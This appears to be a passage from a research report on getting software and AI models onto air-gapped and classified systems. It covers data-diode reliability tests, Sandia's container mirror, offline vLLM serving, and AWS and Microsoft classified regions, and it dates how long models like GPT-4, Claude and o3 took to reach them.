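Grzybowski and Morse compare this to the two generals' problem. Two armies on either side of a fort win only if they attack together, and their generals can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may catch. The first general proposes a time but won't attack until he knows his message arrived. The second general confirms it, but she can't be sure her confirmation arrived, and no number of further messages makes both of them certain. Ordinary networks have the same problem in theory but get close enough to certainty in practice. A one-way link is worse because the sender can't receive any confirmation.

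The sender can only compensate for lost data by sending more than it needs to. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They built a one-way link from about $70 of fiber-optic parts and tested several free programs on it, sending one gigabit (125 MB) of random data 10,000 times for each configuration. Netcat, which has no protection against loss, delivered the data intact 93.89% of the time. Lidi, which adds repair data so the receiver can rebuild missing pieces, succeeded 99.29% of the time with its default of 2% extra data and every time with 50%. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, had no failures when it sent everything twice.

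The 99.29% success rate is for a small file. A 140 GB language model is as large as 1,120 of these files. If failures are independent, lidi's default setting would deliver the whole model intact about once in 3,000 attempts.

Nearly all the loss happened because the receiving program processed incoming data too slowly and its buffer overflowed. The missing pieces came in clusters, so Story and den Besten advise against sending a spare copy right next to the original. Slowing down the transmission sometimes made the loss worse. It is hard to know whether expensive commercial links do better, because their makers don't publish reliability data.

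Repair data doesn't help if the link or the receiving server is down for hours, so the whole file has to be sent again later. Grzybowski and Morse's mirror retries uploads up to a set limit, but presumably only after failures it can detect on its own side, such as a transfer server not responding. If a file disappears after a successful upload, the database may still list the image as processed, in which case the mirror would never send it again.

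For this reason, the engineers planned to add scheduled re-sending, but they had not yet done so in 2023. Extra copies should do little harm, since the receiver can use the digest to recognize an image it already has. The copies need to be spread out in time, because three sent within an hour could all be lost in an outage that lasted an afternoon.

### What went wrong

By 2023 the mirror served six teams and had transferred hundreds of images. The median transfer took about three and a half minutes when the link was working normally. When the link was degraded, a transfer could take as long as 2.5 days, about a thousand times the median. Grzybowski and Morse don't report how often the link was degraded, so their figures don't give an average delay.

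Most interruptions came from other systems that the mirror depends on. Restoring Quay after an error took seven hours on average and 16 at worst, and some images were lost while it was degraded. The mirror was partly responsible, because it sometimes overloaded Quay with requests. The transfer service recovered much faster, in "2:20min" on average and "4:20min" at most. This most naturally means minutes and seconds, as in the slides' median transfer time. Network 2 had only brief errors that cleared up immediately.

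A faster link would therefore have done little for these users. A spare registry, or someone on call to repair the existing one, would probably have helped more.

The vulnerability scans also gave unexpected results, and images that bundle versions for several kinds of processor caused particular trouble. A wrong result is worse than a delay because it could let a flawed image through.

No image failed its checksum test on arrival. This is encouraging because the engineers had listed intermittent corruption as a possible problem and didn't trust the transfer service's own integrity checks. But hundreds of images is a small sample. If there were 300, a true corruption rate of just under 1% could plausibly have produced no failures. The result also covers only the images that arrived.

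### Running language models without the internet

A container image of an AI program usually doesn't include the model's weights, which have to reach the machine separately. In *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center*, Beltre, Ogden and Pedretti (2025) described a workflow that lets Sandia staff run open-weight language models and needs the internet only for the first download. They tried it on three Sandia systems and don't describe any of them as classified. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists one of the three, El Dorado, as restricted but unclassified.

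The user first downloads the model's complete repository from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, so that she doesn't have to go back for the license and documentation. She copies everything to Sandia's central object storage, which is about 30 petabytes and accessible from all the computing platforms. She then starts vLLM, a program for serving language models, from a container image in a local registry.

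By default, vLLM expects an internet connection. It can download a model from Hugging Face on first use, and it reports usage statistics. Sandia's example start-up command includes three settings that make the Hugging Face libraries work offline and three that turn off usage reporting. Without these settings, a program on an isolated network may stall or crash while waiting for a reply. Beltre and colleagues chose vLLM over NIM, NVIDIA's packaged alternative. NIM relies on ready-made hardware profiles, which they warn may not suit the chips in an air-gapped system.

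The same vLLM image didn't run everywhere without changes. It is designed to run as an administrator in an isolated environment, but Apptainer, one of the programs Sandia uses to run containers, runs it as an ordinary user and attaches that user's home directory. vLLM crashed at startup with Apptainer's default settings, and the team had to add several options to fix it.

Large models can take 30 minutes or more to start. If a wrong setting produces an error only at the end of the start-up, five wrong guesses take two and a half hours. On an isolated machine, the user also has to look up the error message on another computer.

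To measure speed, Beltre and colleagues sent 1,000 requests from a public collection of real conversations. They varied how many requests the server handled at once, from one to 1,024:

| System | Model | GPUs (AI processors) | Tokens per second, one request at a time | Highest tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops | Llama 4 Scout | 4 NVIDIA H100 | 103 | 4,313 |
| El Dorado | Llama 4 Scout | 4 AMD MI300A | 48 | 1,899 |
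| Hops | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 NVIDIA H100 | 12.5 | 1,256 |

All the requests to Scout took about 30 minutes on Hops when the server handled them one by one, and about a minute at the highest concurrency setting. The third system, Goodall, ran a compressed version of Scout about as fast as Hops did. The configurations were mostly defaults, and both the models and the version of vLLM are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what the hardware can do today. The team didn't compare offline with online serving, but there is little reason to expect a difference in speed once the model has loaded, because all the computation happens locally.

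Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, was much less dependable. Its weights take up about a terabyte, too much for one node, so the team spread them over four. The first test crashed at 512 simultaneous requests, the second finished, and scheduled maintenance cut the third short. The team was still trying to get the cluster's fast InfiniBand network to work with this setup.

Sandia's newer AI machine, Cronus, may suit such models better. According to Sandia Lab News (2026), each GPU in Cronus has its own connection to the high-speed network, while the four GPUs in each Hops node share two cables.

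Other delays came from ordinary infrastructure. When many nodes requested the same image at once, the registry became a bottleneck. Converting the image to a single file on local storage can avoid this, but it adds a step. One change to network routing also made transfers between Hops and the object storage about ten times faster.

Beltre and colleagues concluded that containers were worth using because they made complex AI software reproducible. Their main complaint was that each platform needs a different, complicated command to start the same image, and they have begun building a tool to hide these differences from users.

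### Sharing software among the three laboratories

Much of the laboratories' scientific software doesn't come in containers. Staff often build it from source code with Spack, a package manager developed at Livermore. Spack has a recipe for each program and works out which versions of other programs that program needs. For a cluster with no internet access, Spack's *Tutorial setup* describes a source mirror, a collection of source code that the user gathers on a connected machine. Spack looks in the mirror before it tries to download anything.

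*Packaging HEP Heterogeneous Mini-apps for Portable Benchmarking and Facility Evaluation* (2025) compares containers and Spack on small particle-physics programs. Containers include all of a program's dependencies but can become very large. Spack takes up less space, but its builds can take a long time and are more likely to fail, so containers suit programs with many dependencies better.

Sharing a Spack collection between laboratories can involve a lot of manual work. *Supporting Hydra at SNL* (Lawson, Beckwith and Heer, 2022) describes how Sandia prepared its machines for Hydra, a Livermore program that simulates matter at extreme energies. Hydra needs several packages that only Livermore can supply. Hydra also had errors with the communication library that Sandia's administrators supported, so the team had to build and maintain another. Someone had to log in with two-factor authentication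 each time the team copied the build recipes from Livermore, and the two laboratories agreed on software versions by email.

The Sandia team also had to test the collection without access to Hydra's source code, so it ran public tests on two representative packages. These tests could confirm that the underlying software worked, but not that Hydra would.

A joint program called Remote Computing Enablement has since automated some of this work. Heer, Santos and colleagues report in *Remote Computing Enablement* that the three laboratories now accept one another's login credentials and have removed gateways that made users authenticate several times. Developers can also start automatic builds and tests at another laboratory from their own code repository. This service depends on software development that costs $425,000 a year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023) announced it for restricted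 unclassified networks in May 2023, and it has since spread to classified machines, including El Capitan and Los Alamos's Crossroads.

These connections link networks at the same level, so they don't have the acknowledgement problem of a one-way link, but staff still have to maintain the software. *Spack Based Production Programming Environments on Cray Shasta* (Ferrell, Goetsch and Lapid) describes Los Alamos's part of a three-laboratory project to manage software with Spack. Installing the whole collection from stored, prebuilt packages took about 20 minutes. But staff released updates by hand every two weeks, and users waited weeks for software they requested. The team thought automatic releases could cut the wait to hours.

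Upgrading Spack itself was harder. One upgrade had taken three people almost a month, and new staff needed months to learn the system. The team nearly abandoned Spack but had no time to find an alternative before its new clusters arrived. It made the system manageable by matching each of its own releases to one of the vendor's and giving each a separate copy of Spack, so old releases never need an upgrade. Any team member can now handle requests for any package, whereas under the old system each package depended on one expert. A Los Alamos National Laboratory poster, *Building Resilient Software Stacks for Production Codes* (2026), is much more positive and reports that Spack significantly reduced the work of adding and maintaining packages. Spack may have improved in the meantime, or the poster may reflect the needs of people who maintain individual programs rather than a whole center's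 collection.

### How far six teams' experience applies elsewhere

The mirror's six teams were a small group by Sandia's standards. *Advanced Simulation and Computing DevOps Unified Environment at Sandia National Laboratories* (Strack and Warnock, 2023) reports that the weapons-simulation program alone had 31 code teams with more than 200 developers in June 2023. The program's common software collection had 34 products and covered open, secure and classified networks. A mirror for all of these teams would send far more requests to a registry that six teams' images had already helped to overload.

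Grzybowski and Morse's median of three and a half minutes is a poor guide to how long it would take to move model weights. The mirror uploaded files in chunks of about 100 MB, five at a time, and its engineers had to manage memory carefully to stop the program from crashing. Llama 4 Scout's weights, at about 200 GB, would need more than 2,000 such chunks.

Other organizations may also start from a different position. In *Birds of a Feather*, Bachicha (2022), who led work on such transfers at Sandia, told colleagues that the national laboratories' problems differ from those of the equipment's usual customers. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, often relied on people burning CDs by hand until it approved an automated route in 2025, according to Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer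 capability to customers*.

Sandia's repair times depend on its own staff and equipment, so another operator can't assume the same seven-hour average. The missing acknowledgement will affect anyone who uses a one-way link, however good the equipment. Any operator that scans images in a registry before sending them will have to either stop transfers or send images unscanned when the registry fails.

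## What AWS and Microsoft disclose about their secret and top-secret regions

AWS and Microsoft have to keep an entire commercial cloud, with dozens of services, running and up to date behind an air gap, whereas Sandia's image mirror served six teams. Neither company seems to have published anything like the transfer times and failure counts that Sandia's engineers reported. They publish launch announcements, product pages, lists of authorized services and job advertisements. The job advertisements are often the most useful, because a company has to give applicants some idea of what the job involves.

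### What is separate about a secret region

A cloud region is a group of data centers that customers use as a single place to run their software. Customers normally reach it over the internet, and the developers of each service can monitor how it performs there. Secret and top-secret regions offer many of the same services without either kind of access. AWS says its top-secret cloud has "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens.

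The buildings are separate, and their locations may be secret. Microsoft says the facilities of Azure Government Top Secret meet ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for SCIFs. Carahsoft's *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a reseller's guide, says that Microsoft doesn't disclose the sites and that only cleared US citizens operate them. Customers connect through the government's classified networks or over private lines from their own secure facilities. For its secret cloud, Microsoft lists a direct connection to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information.

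The companies also have to duplicate their own office systems. Engineers inside an air-gapped region can't reach the main company directory to log in, so the region needs its own. Amazon advertised for an engineer to run email, chat (on Skype for Business, an old Microsoft product), user accounts and a certificate authority (a server that issues the digital certificates computers use to identify themselves) across isolated parts of AWS. According to the advertisement, thousands of people depend on these systems.

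The region also needs its own stores of software. AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, a public list of services authorized by the Defense Department, includes a container registry and a service for building programs from source code in the secret region. A customer can therefore keep and rebuild software there without fetching anything from outside.

### How the regions grew

AWS launched GovCloud, a region for unclassified government work, in 2011. It won a contract in 2013 to supply cloud services to the intelligence agencies through the CIA, and opened its first top-secret region in 2014. According to AWS, this was the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work.

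AWS says it opened its first secret region on November 20, 2017. In Nextgov's *Classified cloud now an option for federal agencies* (2017), the CIA's chief information officer, John Edwards, said he expected the region to have the same effect at the Secret level as the earlier contract had at Top Secret. Edwards was speaking for the main customer at a launch, so his forecast is weak evidence of how well the region later worked. Agencies outside the intelligence community could also use the region if they had access to a Secret network and their own contract.

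AWS then added a second region at each level. The second top-secret region is more than 1,000 miles from the first, so that a disaster at one is unlikely to affect the other. It was open by June 2025, when Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) reported that AWS had two top-secret regions. The second secret region became available on October 22, according to AWS (2025), which is later than the Nextgov title implies.

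Microsoft opened its classified regions later than AWS. It announced Azure Government Secret on October 17, 2017, a month before AWS opened its secret region, but lists a private preview of two regions only in April 2019. It later added a third region and gained accreditation. Microsoft announced that it had finished building its Top Secret regions while it was still working with the government to accredit them. Route Fifty's *Microsoft unwraps top secret cloud* (2021) dates their opening to August 16, 2021, seven years after AWS opened its own.

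| Cloud | First available | Regions disclosed | Accreditations the company names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret | 2014 | Two, over 1,000 miles apart | ICD 503 |
| AWS Secret | November 2017 | Two | Impact Level 6, ICD 503 |
| Azure Government Secret | April 2019 (private preview) | Three, over 500 miles apart | Impact Level 6, ICD 503, JSIG |
| Azure Government Top Secret | August 2021 | "Multiple" | ICD 503, JSIG |

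### What the accreditations cover

ICD 503 is the intelligence community's directive on deciding whether a computer system is safe enough to use. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Defense Department's standard for Secret information in a cloud, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) authorizes cloud services that meet it. JSIG is a guide for special access programs, which limit information to fewer people than clearance alone would.

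DISA's authorizations are provisional, meaning that they cover the provider's part of the system. An agency doesn't have to examine the data center, the hardware or the basic services itself, but it still needs an authorization to operate for whatever it builds on top.

Outside evidence on the security of these regions is scarce. The best comes from an evaluation of AWS's secret region by DISA and members of the intelligence community. According to AWS, the evaluators confirmed that it had effectively implemented 859 security controls, which corresponded to a "moderate" need for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the middle of three levels. AWS gives the result but not the evaluators' findings, so outsiders can't tell what problems they found or how well the controls have worked since. Still, the evaluators worked for the government that owned the secrets, whereas under the draft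 SL5 standard for AI labs, a company's own security chief would accredit its secure rooms.

### How many services are available

Azure Government Top Secret opened with more than 60 services. At the time, Microsoft's secret cloud had 73, up from the "more than 35" Microsoft reported when that cloud was accredited.

Microsoft's current overview gives no number of services for either classified cloud. A separate compliance page lists services by authorization level up to IL6 but omits Top Secret, referring readers to their account representative for those details. According to a footnote in the overview, not every product or feature is available in every environment. A service may therefore lack some of its features in a classified cloud, so a count of services can overstate how closely that cloud matches the commercial one.

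AWS is more open about its secret regions. Its list has 182 entries, of which 79 are authorized at IL6 and 148 at Impact Level 5, which covers the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Seven of the 79 are versions of one database service, so an entry is not always a separate service. The list has no column for Top Secret. Intelligence agencies may use services in the secret regions that only their own officials have authorized.

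For machine learning, the authorized services include SageMaker, which customers use to train and run their own models, and Bedrock, which supplies ready-made language models. Bedrock's companion service for building AI agents is authorized only up to Impact Level 5, as are AWS's tools for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating text, and CodePipeline, which automates the steps from a code change to a release. Kiro, an AI coding tool, was awaiting an independent assessment for the secret region. A research team could probably do its main work in that region, but would have to build its own versions of the missing tools or do without them.

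Services sometimes arrive in batches and sometimes individually. After the secret region opened in 2017, AWS announced 11 more accredited services, and DISA separately authorized 15 at once. AWS made DataSync, a tool for copying large numbers of files, available in the secret region on May 8, 2025 (AWS, 2025). Network Firewall followed three months later, when commercial customers already had it (AWS, 2025). A service needs both installation and authorization, so a customer may be waiting for the company's engineers or for a government official, and the announcements don't specify which.

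### Following a release across the gap

When an AWS developer fixes a fault in a storage service, automated systems can install the new version in one commercial region after another while the developer watches for problems. To reach a top-secret region, the fix has to cross the air gap, and someone with a clearance has to oversee it on the other side. Neither AWS nor Microsoft has published a full account of this process, but some of its stages are publicly known.

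The first is the build. Amazon advertises a team that works on automating the build and deployment of AWS software in "dedicated regions", the company's term for regions that serve a customer with special security requirements. The team's goal is "zero-touch" deployment, with no human involvement. People presumably still do some of the work by hand.

The release then needs checking, but neither company publicly describes what scans its own software must pass before it enters a classified region, or whether a government official reviews each release. Commercial updates arrive constantly, so the government probably approves the process and leaves individual updates to the company. If so, the region's security depends heavily on how well the company protects its unclassified build systems.

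The way data crosses into the classified regions is better documented. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes AWS Diode, a service that controls this flow. A user puts a file in cloud storage on the less protected side, and Diode delivers it to the more protected side. Users can start transfers from their own programs, so nobody has to carry files across by hand. A government test team had assessed the service, and commercial companies could use it only to supply data or services to the US government. AWS doesn't say whether it sends its own releases through Diode. An AWS advertisement for its Cross Domain Services team mentions "services that connect AWS regions of differing security requirements", so the company runs at least one such path permanently.

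In 2025, DISA replaced hand-carried disks with an automated AWS transfer service. DISA announced that it had approved the service four and a half years after AWS described Diode, and Mohseni gave no figures for the service's speed or reliability. The delay may have had more to do with DISA's own approvals than with AWS's technology. Either way, a transfer service can exist for years before a particular customer is allowed to use it.

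Once the release arrives, cleared engineers deploy it. Amazon advertised for an engineer to keep the deployment pipelines for a group of services in sync with the commercial regions, be on call at all hours, and extend the services to new air-gapped regions. A job advertisement for AWS's analytics services also lists replacing blocked software and patching machines. It mentions "parity programs", which suggests that closing the gap with the commercial cloud takes organized effort as well as automation.

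Amazon's *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering* (2025) describes a team set up in April 2024 to standardize how its restricted regions deploy software, maintain machines and replace passwords and keys. AWS had been running a top-secret region for about ten years by then. Different teams had apparently developed different ways of doing the same jobs, perhaps because each could reach only part of the company's usual tools. An AI lab that sets up its first isolated cluster should probably expect a long period of manual work and inconsistent practices.

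### When the developers can't see the fault

The release may then fail in a way it never did outside the classified network. The developer who wrote the fix would normally read the logs, which record what the program was doing, but these are on the classified network. They may contain a customer's file names or search terms, and she may not have the clearance to read them.

Someone with access has to relay information to the teams that own each service. Amazon's job advertisement for the on-call engineer includes "providing insight into the air-gapped operations" to those teams. The engineer might read the logs and describe the error in general terms, or try to reproduce it in the commercial cloud with harmless data. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft explains what the engineer may repeat or who checks it. If their rules are like Livermore's, a reviewer would have to read the log before it could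 be sent out.

Developers often find a fault by adding a line of code to record one more detail and running the program again. Diagnosis is slow under this arrangement because each attempt requires another build, another transfer into the region and another conversation with the engineer inside. An engineer who knows the code well could avoid most of these rounds, but one who looks after many services probably can't know them all well.

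The people who operate the region could also misuse their access. In 2026 Microsoft made "confidential" virtual machines available at every US classification level, partly to reduce this risk. Hardware in the processor keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory, so an operator who controls the host computer shouldn't be able to read it. The announcement covers machines with AMD processors. Protecting a large AI model this way would also require protection on the GPUs that run it.

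### Public manuals for similar products

Google and Microsoft also sell cloud software that customers install on isolated hardware and update themselves. The public manuals for these products describe the stages that an update to an air-gapped cloud has to go through. The products are only analogues of the secret regions, where the provider's own staff do the updating on a far larger scale.

Google's *Update and patch device* covers a small air-gapped appliance:

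1. On a connected laptop, the operator downloads the release and uses Google's public key to check a digital signature.
2. She copies the files to a USB drive and carries it to a computer inside the isolated environment.
3. She checks the signature again, unpacks the files and confirms the version number.
4. She signs in and requests the roles she needs for the upgrade, including two for diagnosing problems.
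5. A single command tests the equipment, loads the software into a local registry, and upgrades the management software, services, operating systems, network switch and storage in order.

The repeated signature check should catch any tampering on the way, as long as the operator has a trustworthy copy of the key. If she carries the key on the same USB drive as the update, someone who could replace the update could replace the key too. A cloud update can also include new software for the switches and storage, and a fault in either could stop everything that depends on it.

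Microsoft's procedures leave more to the customer. *Use offline download in AKS on Azure Local and Windows Server* describes how operators can download files elsewhere, scan them, move them with any tool they like and install from a local folder. For another product, Azure Stack Hub, Microsoft advises doing maintenance outside business hours where possible. It also notes that the hardware maker may release drivers and other low-level software separately, which the operator imports in the same way. An isolated system can therefore have several suppliers with different release schedules that someone has to track.

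Independent opinion of these products is less enthusiastic than the marketing. In *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, Gaynor (2026) warned that the version of Azure Local that runs without a connection to Microsoft's public cloud has burdensome requirements and limited services. Customers must also justify to Microsoft why they need it. Azure Local runs on customers' own hardware, and the secret regions may well be better, but there seems to be no comparable independent review of them.

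### Software from other companies

Customers of a secret region also need software that AWS doesn't make. Tucci's *AWS Marketplace now available in the AWS Secret Region* announced a catalog of 170 products from 30 vendors, including databases, security tools and machine-learning software. The catalog extended a marketplace that AWS had set up for the intelligence agencies in 2016.

AWS scans and tests every product, and verifies that it works in the region, before listing it. The government separately vets each vendor for foreign ownership, control or influence. This is much stricter than Livermore's mirror of Python packages, which any user can add to, but the selection is much narrower. A researcher who needs an obscure library won't find it among 170 commercial products, and would have to bring it in through a transfer service or build it from source. Vetting vendors for foreign ties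 also doesn't prevent them from shipping products with serious flaws.

In 2026 AWS advertised for an engineer to help more outside software vendors and AI companies get their products into classified and air-gapped environments. The engineer would start with a priority group of vendors and then develop processes that work for the rest, so AWS doesn't seem to regard this work as routine yet. The job also includes "Model Parity", which means working with AI companies to get their models into these clouds.

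### New arrangements in 2026

Three announcements in the summer of 2026 extended commercial clouds to new kinds of classified work or brought in new suppliers.

The NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud, built with AWS, matters mainly because it can hold nuclear weapons data. That data falls under a separate law, so a cloud's approval for ordinary Secret information doesn't automatically cover it. NNSA plans to use the cloud for product development, simulation and data analysis, and to give weapons designers and producers a common set of tools. The cloud will also hold the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program to apply AI to science that a presidential order launched in November 2025.

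In its announcement, the NNSA doesn't say whether the environment shares hardware with AWS's existing secret regions, which AI models it offers, or how users will move work between it and the laboratories' supercomputers. The claim that this is the first such cloud with enterprise authorization is more reliable than most claims in this field because it comes from the customer as well as the seller. The promised benefits to collaboration are still predictions.

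AWS also opened its secret cloud to contractors' own classified work. Defense companies had generally run their own classified programs on computers in their own buildings. With AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, cleared contractors and research institutions can instead rent computers in AWS's eastern secret region. DISA has given the service a provisional IL6 authorization, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees its users under the same rules it applies to their own classified systems. An AWS vice president said in Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) that working out the arrangement with the two agencies had taken years.

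According to Amazon, a contractor can set up a new classified environment in days, instead of the months it would take to buy hardware and prepare a facility. This is plausible if the contractor already has the required secure facility, approval from the overseeing agency and private connection to the region, but Amazon doesn't say how long these take to get. Northrop Grumman, the first user, praised the speed in Amazon's announcement but gave no measurements. The service is of little direct use to an AI lab that wants to protect its weights, because it is for classified programs and model weights normally aren't classified.

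AWS's partnership with Westway Services Group gives approved companies the use of accredited secure rooms connected to the top-secret cloud. AWS says companies wait weeks for access, compared with years if they have to arrange their own rooms. Even if that estimate is optimistic, it implies that small companies had been losing far more time to buildings and approvals than to a shortage of servers.

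CoreWeave is trying to enter the market without first building its own classified business. On July 30 it announced a plan to serve the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Constantin, who describes clearance as a tighter constraint than chips, reports that Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. Leidos (2026) presented the plan as a response to fast-growing demand for secure AI in the intelligence community.

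AWS and Microsoft built up their own cleared workforces over many years. Dividing the work with Leidos could let CoreWeave enter much sooner. But if Leidos's staff operate software that CoreWeave's engineers wrote, the report of a fault may have to pass between two companies as well as across an air gap before anyone can fix it. The July announcement described a collaboration, so there are no customer results yet to judge it by.

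## How long AI models take to reach classified systems

AI models are among the few products whose arrival on classified systems outsiders can date, because the cloud company or national laboratory often announces it. The update lag is the time between a model's public release and its arrival on a classified system. From GPT-4 onward, it has ranged from five weeks to nearly two years.

Four dates matter: when the developer released the model, when someone installed it on the classified system, when an official authorized its use there, and when users could start work. Announcements often don't make clear which of these steps have happened. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use in top secret* (2024), William Chappell, a Microsoft chief technology officer, described the company's AI tools as "now available" for top-secret uses. But the government hadn't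 accredited GPT-4 for that work, so Pentagon officials couldn't use it yet.

In the table below, "by" marks the date on which a company or laboratory confirmed a step that may have happened earlier.

| Model and classified system | Public release | Installed | Authorized | Available to users | Lag from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Azure Top Secret | March 14, 2023 | By May 7, 2024 | By January 16, 2025 | Unclear | 22 months, to authorization |
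| GPT-4o, Azure Top Secret | May 13, 2024 | Not disclosed | By January 16, 2025 | By January 16, 2025 | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), AWS Top Secret | October 22, 2024 | Not disclosed | By launch | Probably by February 2025 | About 4 months at most |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Livermore | December 6, 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | By October 14, 2025 | About 10 months at most |
| Llama 4 Scout, Livermore | April 5, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | October 2025 to March 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
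| o3, Venado at Los Alamos | April 16, 2025 | Weights delivered in May 2025 | Not disclosed | By August 28, 2025 | 4.4 months at most |
| gpt-oss-120b, Livermore | August 5, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 to 8 months |
| GPT-5.2, Azure Secret and Top Secret | December 11, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | By January 15, 2026 | 5 weeks |

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's classified clouds

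Microsoft announced on May 7, 2024 that it had installed GPT-4 in its top-secret cloud, almost 14 months after OpenAI released the model to the public. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024), the company had been working on this for about 18 months, which puts the start around November 2022, four months before GPT-4's release. Much of the work therefore probably went into building Microsoft's first isolated service for running OpenAI's models.

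Chappell wouldn't predict when GPT-4 would be ready for use, because the government controlled the accreditation. The government had a say in how Microsoft deployed the model and presented it to users. Eight months later, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) reported that 26 more products in its top-secret cloud, including the Azure OpenAI Service, were now authorized under the intelligence agencies' directive, ICD 503.

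By then, Microsoft was citing GPT-4o as an example of a model that customers could use. OpenAI had released GPT-4o six days after Microsoft announced the GPT-4 installation. Classified users may have skipped GPT-4 altogether. They had waited 22 months for a model of that kind, but the one they got was only eight months old. The 22-month wait is the better measure of how long it takes to set up such a service from nothing.

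Users at the Secret level had a similar wait. Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency had authorized Azure OpenAI in early February. Microsoft (2025) announced about ten weeks later, on April 16, that the service was authorized in all of the company's US government clouds. A lag calculated from announcement dates can therefore overstate the actual wait as well as understate it.

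GPT-5.2 reached classified systems much faster than GPT-4. Microsoft (2026) announced on January 15 that GPT-5.2 was available in both classified clouds, 35 days after its public release. For GPT-4, the time from public release to installation alone was 12 times as long.

Even when a model reaches a classified cloud soon after its release, it keeps aging until its successor arrives. If Microsoft added nothing between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the best OpenAI model in its top-secret cloud was 20 months old on the day before the upgrade. (Microsoft may well have added others without a blog post.) In September 2026, when GPT-5.2 was nine months old, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced three versions of GPT-5.6 for Azure Government, the company's unclassified government cloud, but didn't mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds.

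Reports differ on whether classified users can train these models further. Nextgov/FCW wrote that users would not be able to train GPT-4 on new data, while Chappell told DefenseScoop that they could fine-tune it. Microsoft's January 2025 announcement supports Chappell, since it covers customers who choose to fine-tune models on their own data. Microsoft also promised in the announcement that OpenAI would not receive customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects customers, but OpenAI presumably learns little about how its models fail in classified work as a result.

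### Claude in AWS's top-secret cloud

AWS did not announce its first language model for top-secret work until customers could use it. Bedrock, its service for ready-made models, launched in the top-secret cloud with authority to operate and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS called this the latest Claude model and looked ahead to further launches "throughout 2025". Anthropic released its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24, 2025, so the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet probably reached the top-secret cloud within about four months of its release.

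That is half the lag of GPT-4o in Microsoft's cloud, but it isn't good evidence that AWS worked faster. Microsoft announced its installation before accreditation, so the wait for accreditation was public. AWS has not said when it started work on Bedrock for the region or when it installed Claude there.

The service also launched without Knowledge Bases, which lets a model look things up in a customer's documents, and Agents, which lets it carry out multi-step tasks. AWS planned to add both later. The announcement nonetheless lists searching classified document collections as a use. Early customers who wanted to do this would have had to build the search system themselves, so they would have waited longer for it than for the model.

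### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

The best-documented delivery of a frontier model to a government machine is OpenAI's installation on Venado at Los Alamos. The agreement dates from January 30, 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model", a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a classified network.

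OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases that May. On August 28, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer and that the machine was now on a classified network.

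It took seven months to get from the agreement to confirmation that a model was on the classified system, but only 19 weeks from o3's release. The second figure makes the project look faster than it was, because the parties could prepare the machine and settle terms before o3 was public. They also benefited from leaving the choice of model open. If the agreement had named only o1, released in December 2024, users would have started with a model almost nine months old. Even o3 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when Los Alamos made its announcement, since GPT-5 had come out three weeks earlier.

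The date of the first classified use is uncertain. Los Alamos said only that Venado had moved "earlier this year", while Vox puts the move in August. Vox also reports that the model at first served a wide range of scientific research and that weapons research came after the move. If Vox is right, scientists may have had up to three months with o3 before it could be used on classified data. That time would have been useful for finding faults, which is why Livermore first ran El Capitan on an open network.

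Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use the model from their desktop computers as they would an ordinary chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Neither he nor the laboratory has said how many users or requests there are. Livermore staff may also be able to reach the model through one of their own tools. *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa* (Venezuela, 2025) lists Venado among the compatible services, though with an unexplained asterisk.

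Los Alamos names plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats among the intended subjects. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, mentioned analyzing diagnostic data and improving the design of experiments. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find a high explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, or weapon parts that are cheaper to make. These are plans and hopes, and neither Los Alamos nor Vox describes any finished classified research that depended on o3. Officials also didn't let Keating question the model. Staff enthusiasm is decent evidence that the tool saves time, but weak evidence about the quality of its answers.

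According to Vox, the move also cut off a number of unclassified research projects that had been using Venado, which is one big reason for the plan to install Mission and Vision.

OpenAI let its weights go to a building it doesn't control, which is the most interesting part of the case for an AI lab. Carrying them in briefcases kept them off any network on the way, and it was practical even for a large model because a few solid-state drives can hold many terabytes. Once installed, the weights sit on a machine with no internet connection, among staff the government has vetted.

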